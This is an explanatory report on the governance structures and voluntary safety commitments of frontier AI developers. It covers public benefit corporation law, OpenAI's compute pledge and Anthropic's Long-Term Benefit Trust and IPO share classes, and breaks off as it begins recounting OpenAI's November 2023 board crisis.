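# Company Trusts and Voluntary Safety Commitments at Frontier AI Developers, and Whether They Can Be Enforced

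## What these arrangements are and who can enforce them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Leaders at several of these companies have warned that the technology could do enormous harm, but for most of the industry's short history, no laws were aimed at that danger. Some of the companies created their own restraints. Anthropic's founders, for instance, believed that AI developers did not yet face the outside limits that constrain other powerful technologies, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an essay by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped the company design the trust.

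There are two kinds of restraint. The first is a body with power over the company, such as a trust that elects some of its directors (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust), a nonprofit that controls the business (the OpenAI Foundation), or a board committee that can hold back a product. The second is a voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that no law required the company to make. Companies have made these promises to governments and in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which precautions.

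A body can respond to a problem that nobody foresaw, but its members may lack information or may simply choose not to act. A promise can be precise enough for anyone to check, yet it has no force of its own once the company finds it inconvenient. Either way the hard part is enforcement, which means making the company comply when it would rather not. Four questions bring out how much enforcement an arrangement allows:

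- Who can invoke it? Somebody needs the right to complain, whether that is a trustee, a stockholder, a regulator or a member of the public.
- What can they order? Stopping a model's release is a much larger power than asking for an explanation.
- Who can change or withdraw it? If the company can cancel the restraint alone, the restraint lasts only as long as the company wants it.
- What can outsiders see? A breach that nobody outside can detect costs the company very little.

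### Directors, shares and trusts

Most of these arrangements are built from ordinary company law. A corporation's board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty towards the corporation and its stockholders, and to put those interests above their own. Stockholders elect the directors, but a company can divide its stock into classes with different voting rights and give one class the power to fill particular board seats. Anthropic did this when it created the Class T share, which lets the Trust elect certain directors.

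In a trust, trustees hold property that the law obliges them to use for somebody else, such as the children of the person who set the trust up. These beneficiaries can normally sue if the trustees misuse the property. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so it has no beneficiary who can sue. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, permits such trusts and lets the trust document name someone to enforce them. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trust document gives that right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The Trust can therefore be enforced by the company it oversees and by investors whose returns its decisions might reduce. The document does not give this right to the public, whose long-term benefit is the Trust's stated purpose.

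### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company with a public mission written into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the certificate. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

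The word "balance" is vague, and the statute gives directors wide discretion in applying it. A director satisfies her duties if she is informed, has no conflict of interest, and makes a decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A stockholder who thinks the board raced ahead with a dangerous model would therefore have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could defend their choice. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, although it gives a director a stake in growth.

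The remedies are also limited. Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A stockholder who won would probably get a court order about future conduct but no money from the directors.

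The form is therefore more useful to directors who want to put safety first than to anyone trying to compel directors who do not. A board that delays a profitable product for the sake of the mission can cite section 365 to investors who object. That protection may matter a great deal in practice, but the board still decides whether to put safety first.

Section 367 then limits who can bring the case at all. Plaintiffs must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the requirement becomes the lesser of 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million. For a company worth V dollars, then, the minimum holding is:

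- before listing: 0.02 × V
- after listing: the smaller of 0.02 × V and $2 million

Take a company worth $1.5 trillion. Before it lists, plaintiffs need 2% of that, or $30 billion in shares. Very few people or institutions on earth could assemble such a stake, and those who could would mostly be the founders and large investors who stand to gain most from rapid growth. On the day the company lists, the bar drops to $2 million, which is one part in 750,000 of the company and 15,000 times less than the day before. A pension fund would clear it easily, and so would many wealthy individuals. (The two listed-company tests meet at a value of $100 million. For any listed company larger than that, only the fixed sum matters.)

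A stock market listing would thus do more to widen the right to sue than almost any change in a company's governance documents, even though people usually worry that listing adds pressure for profit. But Section 367 leaves in place the other conditions on derivative suits, which are suits that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. One condition is that the plaintiff already held stock when the disputed decision was made, so someone who first buys shares after a safety failure cannot bring a derivative suit over it, even if they buy $2 million worth.

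Ordinary Delaware corporations set no minimum holding for derivative suits, as Open Casebook notes, so a stockholder who sues over a PBC's mission faces a higher bar than one who sues a conventional company over ordinary mismanagement. The version in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) covered only derivative suits, which left room to argue that a small stockholder could bring another kind of suit. Delaware has since extended the threshold to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", and Practical Law's guide for lawyers, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), already describes the broader rule.

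Members of the public cannot enforce the statute. Under section 365, directors do not owe a person a duty just because she has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Even if they did, section 367 would bar her from suing over it unless she owned enough stock. Someone injured by an AI product may have other claims, such as negligence, but she cannot ask a court to decide whether the board gave enough weight to humanity's interests.

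Public officials have broader powers of enforcement. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and the state's attorney general said in a statement carried by Delaware News (2025) that she and her Californian counterpart have a continuing duty to hold it accountable. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of endangering the public and relying on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Consumer-protection and securities law can apply to a company's promises in ways that the PBC statute cannot.

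The statute also does not guarantee that outsiders learn anything. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement of the public benefit objectives its board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, the facts on how the company has done, and an assessment of its success. The company must publish the statement or obtain outside certification only if its own certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

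The Delaware subchapter requires no special vote for a company to stop being a PBC. The company follows the ordinary procedure for amending its certificate, in which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, so founders who control the votes can end the arrangement when they like.

### xAI's brief spell as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's company xAI shows how quietly that can happen, though under Nevada law. X.AI Corp. was formed there on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business register. Peterson revealed in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* that it was a for-profit benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada's disclosure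 rules looked stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and had to publish a report on its public impact.

No such report appeared. xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relayed a CNBC investigation of the state's records. xAI publicized the change so little that a lawyer for Musk was still calling it a public benefit corporation in May 2025, when Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, which he had helped to found.

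MediaPost also repeated CNBC's observation that, a month after giving up the status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, and that the pollution controls it had promised were not yet in place. The timing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that the legal form had restrained xAI. The company had ignored the reporting duty while it still applied, and nobody seems to have made it comply. The case establishes only that a company could claim credit for a public mission, skip the reports and remove the mission from its certificate, with a filing in a state register as the only public trace.

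### DeepMind's attempts to leave Google

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had tried something more ambitious years earlier. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of reporting by the magazine *1843*. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also provided for an ethics board with sole control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might create. AGI means a system about as capable as a person across all kinds of intellectual work.

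On paper, this arrangement was stronger than most later ones because it gave a separate body control of an entire technology. Its actual strength is hard to judge. One unnamed person familiar with the deal supplied both the account of the contract and the claim that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. The companies did not disclose who sat on the board, though DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be members. Once Google owned DeepMind, any lawsuit to enforce the agreement would presumably have been brought by a subsidiary against the parent that controlled its budget.

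The founders evidently thought the contract was not enough, because they spent years trying to leave Google. Two of the three, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) takes this account from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Mallaby drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the account relies a good deal on one side's recollection.

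Contemporary reports broadly agree that DeepMind's managers, seeking independence from its owner, had proposed several structures, including a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. Singh (2021), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* story in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, added that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

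Independence might not have made DeepMind more careful. Axios presents DeepMind's failure to break away from Google as lucky, because Google's cash lets it pursue long-term research without scrambling for revenue. Hassabis has said that he feels no immediate pressure to make hasty decisions about making money. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise enormous sums from investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and investors can also put pressure on a lab. But DeepMind is free from that pressure only as long as Google allows it.

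### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI's best-known early safety promise was a commitment of computing power, not a new structure of the kind DeepMind's founders wanted. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a team called Superalignment, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the team was to work out within four years how to do this for systems far more intelligent than humans. OpenAI said it would dedicate to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, which for AI means mainly access to large numbers of specialised chips.

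OpenAI promised alignment research 20% of the compute it had secured "to date". Those words point to a fixed base, the compute secured by July 2023, but some coverage dropped them. The South China Morning Post described 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of everything the company would have. The difference is large because AI companies' computing capacity grows so fast. If OpenAI spread the promised amount evenly over four years, at 5% of the 2023 base each year, while its capacity doubled annually, capacity in the fourth year would be eight times the base and the alignment share would be about 0.6% of the total.

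The schedule was just as unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to a source familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. It was also unclear which teams would receive the compute. OpenAI had pledged it to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could in principle count work done outside the Superalignment team toward the pledge.

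OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests for more. Five of them thought the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

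The refusals are better evidence that OpenAI was not on course to keep its promise than the percentage of compute the team received. An even schedule over four years would have delivered only about 4% of the 2023 base in ten months, so a team that had received nothing near 20% by May 2024 might still have been on track. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute, without giving the base or the period. Even that share would have met the commitment on the loosest schedule that Kahn's source described. But a company on course to keep its promise has little reason to keep refusing the team's requests for chips, and the refusals are hard to reconcile with an announcement that called the problem one of the most important of our time.

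Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI defended the reorganisation by saying it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them apart. His headline shows that some observers were open to the idea. Safety researchers who work beside the people building the models may well have more influence than a separate group. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued for closer testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. These arguments don't show whether OpenAI moved the 20% of compute along with the researchers, and if it did, it could have published the figures.

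Nobody could make OpenAI keep the promise. The announcement named no auditor or reporting date and did not specify a unit of measurement. The team could request chips, but the executives who had made the promise decided whether to grant the requests, and they could dissolve the team without anyone's consent. Only people who worked at OpenAI could notice a shortfall, and they had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork. Kahn's sources still insisted on anonymity, some for fear of losing their jobs and some their equity.

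On the most generous reading of its commitment, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to deliver the compute, four years after the announcement.

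## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's promise of compute depended on the executives who had made it. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, wanted a restraint that did not depend only on their own goodwill, so they gave a group of outsiders the legal right to choose some of the company's directors. A first version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for an early funding round in 2021. When Anthropic announced the finished version, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it wrote that the committee had not been due to elect a director until 2023 and that the company had spent the interval reworking the legal structure and looking for members.

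### The 2023 design

Public benefit corporation status lets directors weigh the public's interests, but they still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder that can vote but has no financial interest in the share price.

Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create the Class T stock when its Series C funding round closed in 2023. The trustees can remove the directors they elect, which gives the Trust some continuing influence over them. But these directors owe the corporation the same fiduciary duties as any other director, and the trustees cannot tell them how to vote.

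Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, with each increase following either the passage of time or a fundraising milestone. The Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure. It also believed that a young company often works best with few people to consult, while a mature one affects society more and needs more checks. At the same time, it gave a board seat to the investors in the Series C and later rounds.

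Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a development nonprofit
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US

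Trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but the trustees make the choice. The short terms let trustees replace a colleague who neglects the job, but also one who annoys them.

None of the trustees has a financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so trustees must see that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who disregarded the stockholders altogether, even to advance safety, would be breaking the terms of the Trust.

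The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or where the expense or effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. It must also give the Trust advance notice of certain actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the certificate as it stood shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors or replace them, but it doesn't let the trustees stop the action themselves.

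The Trust can therefore order very little directly, and it cannot hold back a model or set a budget for safety research. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

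The trustees cannot dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic either. The Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even once it had appointed three of the five directors, a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published shortly after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then lost the fight over his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought it could happen.

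Hadfield's view fits the Trust's design better. The board has the power to dismiss a chief executive, and trustees who choose most of the board can choose directors willing to use that power. If that could never happen, the Trust would be of little use in the emergencies it exists for.

### How the Trust has used its seats

The Trust could fill one board seat in 2023. The schedule gave it a second in July 2024 and a third, enough for a majority of the five-member board, in November 2024. The Trust filled these seats slowly, with Jay Kreps, a technology executive, joining in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. By 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, four of them chosen by the Trust. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had taken the Trust's other two seats.

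Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026 that Narasimhan's arrival had given directors appointed by the Trust a majority on the board. The Trust had gained the right to appoint a majority well over a year earlier.

The Trust's appointees held a majority only briefly, until Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest. As loops pointed out, the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors whom the Trust had chosen and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors holding preferred stock had elected. The certificate gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months before the listing, Dario Amodei could have won a vote in which all three of the Trust's directors opposed him.

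Nothing suggests that anyone planned this, and finding a good director takes time. But the trustees could have ended it by filling the seat, and during those months Anthropic was settling the share structure it would go public with.

Anthropic announced the appointments to the Trust of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had co-led the state's working group on frontier AI models, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Cuéllar then left, and by September 2026 the Trust had three members, down from its usual five. Shah and Bernanke were two of the three. Since Bernanke was not an original trustee, at least three of the original five had left within about three years.

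The newer trustees appear to have more expertise in institutions than in AI. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That may suit trustees whose main task is choosing directors, but it is less suitable if they have to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous, or whether their directors have understood a warning from the company's researchers.

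The Trust is not publicly known to have changed any decision by Anthropic, even though the company has made some very large ones since 2023, including removing its promise to pause development. The Trust's visible record consists of its appointments. This record is weak evidence that the Trust is passive, because trustees and directors would normally settle disagreements in private, and managers may drop a plan they expect the directors to reject. It is equally weak evidence of influence. The Trust has no duty to make public filings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it quietly persuades management or goes along with whatever management wants.

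### The stock market listing and the five share classes

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and revised the terms on 17 November in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale of about 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, the largest base offering on record. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers.

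The buyers received money rights and very few votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
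| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which includes electing the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Class N shares carry no vote, so Anthropic can take large sums from other technology companies without giving them a say in its elections. The shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

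The members of Founder LLC are Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote its single share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so any four of them control the 50.1% of voting rights. Even with his sister's support, Dario Amodei needs two more founders, whereas Elon Musk holds the power himself at SpaceX. But nobody else can outvote the group, as Wise (2026) stressed in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders' percentage does not depend on how much of the company they own, and issuing more stock will not dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relayed a CNBC report on the prospectus.

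The founders' actual share of the vote is larger than 50.1%, because they hold Class A stock as well. Each has a further 1.6% of the total votes after the offering, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported. Together they have:

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

The same ownership figures imply that investors in the offering paid $81.3 billion for roughly 6.5% of the general vote. Dario Amodei's 241.9 million shares are 3.2% of Class A after the offering, so there are about 7.5 billion Class A shares in all. The 980 million shares in the offering are 13% of those, and Class A as a whole carries 49.9% of the general vote.

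Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, grouped the arrangement with that of the New York Times, among others. Technology founders commonly keep control through special stock, but Anthropic is unusual in splitting control between its founders and a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

The split gives each side a veto over some of the largest decisions. The board has to propose any change to the certificate of incorporation, so ending Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would require both the agreement of a majority of the directors and the founders' votes. The strength of the Trust's veto depends on whether it really controls a majority of the board.

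### Whether the Trust controls three seats or four

Published accounts differ on how the new board is chosen. The Tech Portal reported that the Class T share carries the right to elect four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors, the other stockholders elect three, and the Trust nominates the seventh. The board's nominating committee, which the founders expect to control, must consent before the seventh director can be seated or removed.

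The wording of the prospectus reconciles the two accounts. On its first page, Anthropic states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who will be a majority of the authorised board. With seven seats on the board, at least four must be Class T. The word "generally" leaves room for an exception, such as a committee's right to refuse one of the four. The best reading is that the Trust elects four directors, but the committee can reject its choice for one of those seats.

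The exception warrants some caution because it comes from a single news report, which also rounds the founders' vote up to 51%. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, partly supports it, reporting that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust can elect most of its board. The Trust's majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee whose consent the Trust needs for its fourth director.

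The difference between three seats and four would matter most in a crisis. If the trustees lost confidence in the chief executive and wanted the board to dismiss him, the motion would need four votes with all seven directors voting.

- **The Trust fills four seats freely.** It can look for four directors who are willing to dismiss him, and the motion passes 4–3 even if everyone else opposes it.
- **The committee must consent to the fourth director.** The Trust can count on three votes at most. The founders can also count on three, because their 50.1% decides who fills the other seats. The seventh director, who had to be acceptable to both sides, casts the deciding vote.
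- **The two sides cannot agree and the seventh seat stays empty.** The vote is 3–3, the motion fails and the chief executive stays.

If the tie-breaking rule in the earlier certificate survived the offering, an empty seat would also help the chief executive on other questions, and the founders would have little reason to rush a decision on a nominee they disliked. But they cannot fill the seat with their own candidate, because only the Trust can nominate one. Under the consent rule, the Trust can stop the founders from taking over the board but cannot be sure of taking it over itself.

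### Who can change or override the Trust

The 2023 documents provided three ways to amend the Trust or its rights, as Morley and colleagues describe them:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that they would have been striking agreements with directors they had chosen themselves.
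- A supermajority of the stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. The supermajority required grew as the Trust gained seats.

Neither Morley's essay, Anthropic's announcement nor the certificate of incorporation gave the percentages. In the certificate, loops found nothing that let stockholders override the Trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which had not been published by early October 2026. The certificate also mentioned a voting agreement, likewise unpublished, which seems to include the Trust as a party. That agreement might restrict how the Trust picks directors or might equally be harmless, but outsiders could not check.

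The offering appears to have changed who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the full prospectus that the founders can do so if the employees join them, though his summary gives no figure for the majority they need. This would help explain Class E stock, which has no economic value and gives employees a vote only on limited matters. Outside investors seem to have lost influence, since all holders of Class A stock together would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not outvote Founder LLC.

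Employees are an important but untested check on the founders. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might well refuse to help their managers disable the Trust. But they also work for those managers, and many own stock. According to TIME, OpenAI employees who held valuable equity joined the successful campaign to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic employees could likewise side with management if they believed the trustees were about to wreck the company.

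### The argument over whether the Trust has power

The best-known criticism is an earlier post on the website AI Lab Watch, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It notes that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. It argues that because Anthropic had not published the details, it had never shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. On this view, Anthropic was taking credit for a restraint whose strength outsiders could not verify.

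A commenter on the same post observed that how serious this is depends on who owns the voting shares. A supermajority is much easier to assemble from a few investors who talk every week than from hundreds who disagree. The commenters also discussed the more cynical possibility that the Trust exists to protect Anthropic's leaders from stockholders, not to bind those leaders. One reply was that public benefit corporation status already gives directors that protection. It does, but the Trust also keeps investors from replacing the directors who rely on it.

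Anthropic's reason for having an override is sensible. The company called the Trust an experiment and did not expect to get it right the first time. Five people who choose their own successors could become careless or develop strange views, and without an override nobody could correct them. Anthropic also wanted the arrangement to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, so it tried to meet both aims by raising the required supermajority over time, as it gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

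That is a good argument for an override, but it doesn't explain why the percentage should be secret. A Trust that 60% of the votes can abolish is a much weaker restraint than one that takes 95%. Publishing the number would have done Anthropic little harm and answered much of the criticism.

The founders' new voting power has opened a second dispute. The argument for it is that investors were always the most likely threat to the Trust. They stand to lose money when a company delays a product for safety, and under the 2023 design a large enough group of them could remove the trustees' powers. Investors can no longer outvote the founders, whom the prospectus describes, according to The Straits Times, as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic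 CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

The case against giving the founders this much power is that the Trust exists to supervise them. Two of them run the company, and most of the others lead important parts of it. If they can fill three board seats, refuse the Trust's choice for a fourth, and abolish the Trust's powers with their employees' help, the Trust restrains them only as long as they accept it. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running Anthropic largely as they see fit.

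Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. Founder control protects the Trust from investors who want faster growth, but not from founders who come to want the same thing or who convince themselves in good faith that a risky release serves the mission. The danger from founders deserves more attention than it gets. Each founder held about 240 million shares before the offering, worth about $20 billion at the offer price before subtracting the cost of exercising options. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to favor growth, though a higher share price still means more money for causes they care about.

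The trustees do not have this problem, but the directors they appoint may. Anthropic observed in 2023 that paying directors in stock ties them to investors' interests. Hastings, the lead independent director, has 9,410 shares through stock awards, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, and Liddell was considering a purchase of about $3 million, Financial Express reported. These are small sums for very rich men, and Hastings could not take money from the charitable fund for himself. But they show that the Trust's insulation from the share price covers the trustees and not the directors they appoint.

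Liddell and Narasimhan also make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the directors who oversee Anthropic's models most closely both come from the Trust's side of the board. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines and knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until the evidence is good enough. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell it.

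Commercial pressure can also reach Anthropic without any stockholder voting. The company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. If it paused model releases for long, Anthropic would still owe this money while its income fell, and neither the Class F share nor the Class T share can prevent that. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust could hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point, according to Head Topics. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

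The Trust's position should improve if the founders leave. The Standard reported that once most of them have gone and the Class F share has ended, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace every director elected by ordinary stockholder vote, and would still not control the Trust's seats. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point on. But Anthropic has also provided for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone not committed to the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions, but there would be no trustees to replace them if they did not.

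## OpenAI's nonprofit control, from the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman to the 2025 restructuring

Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors they elect. OpenAI originally gave stronger powers to a charity, whose board controlled the whole business and could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later. OpenAI has since adopted a narrower arrangement, in which the charity chooses the company's directors and keeps some authority over safety but no longer runs the business.

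### The original structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no owners and with directors who owed their duties to its charitable purpose. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board kept full legal control of this subsidiary. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and were warned in the subsidiary's operating agreement that the mission came ahead of their profits.

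OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get everything beyond that. A cap this high mattered only if OpenAI built AGI and captured a large part of the world economy, in which case most of the gains would go to charity. The nonprofit's ordinary stake was small by comparison, at about 2% according to 2023 press reports cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the company's conversion plans.

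The nonprofit was also supposed to govern AGI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, so the board could have kept an AGI system off the market if it thought that was best for humanity.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The Charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and the Charter gave nobody else a way to invoke the promise.

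### Five days in November 2023

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board that autumn. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Three more directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

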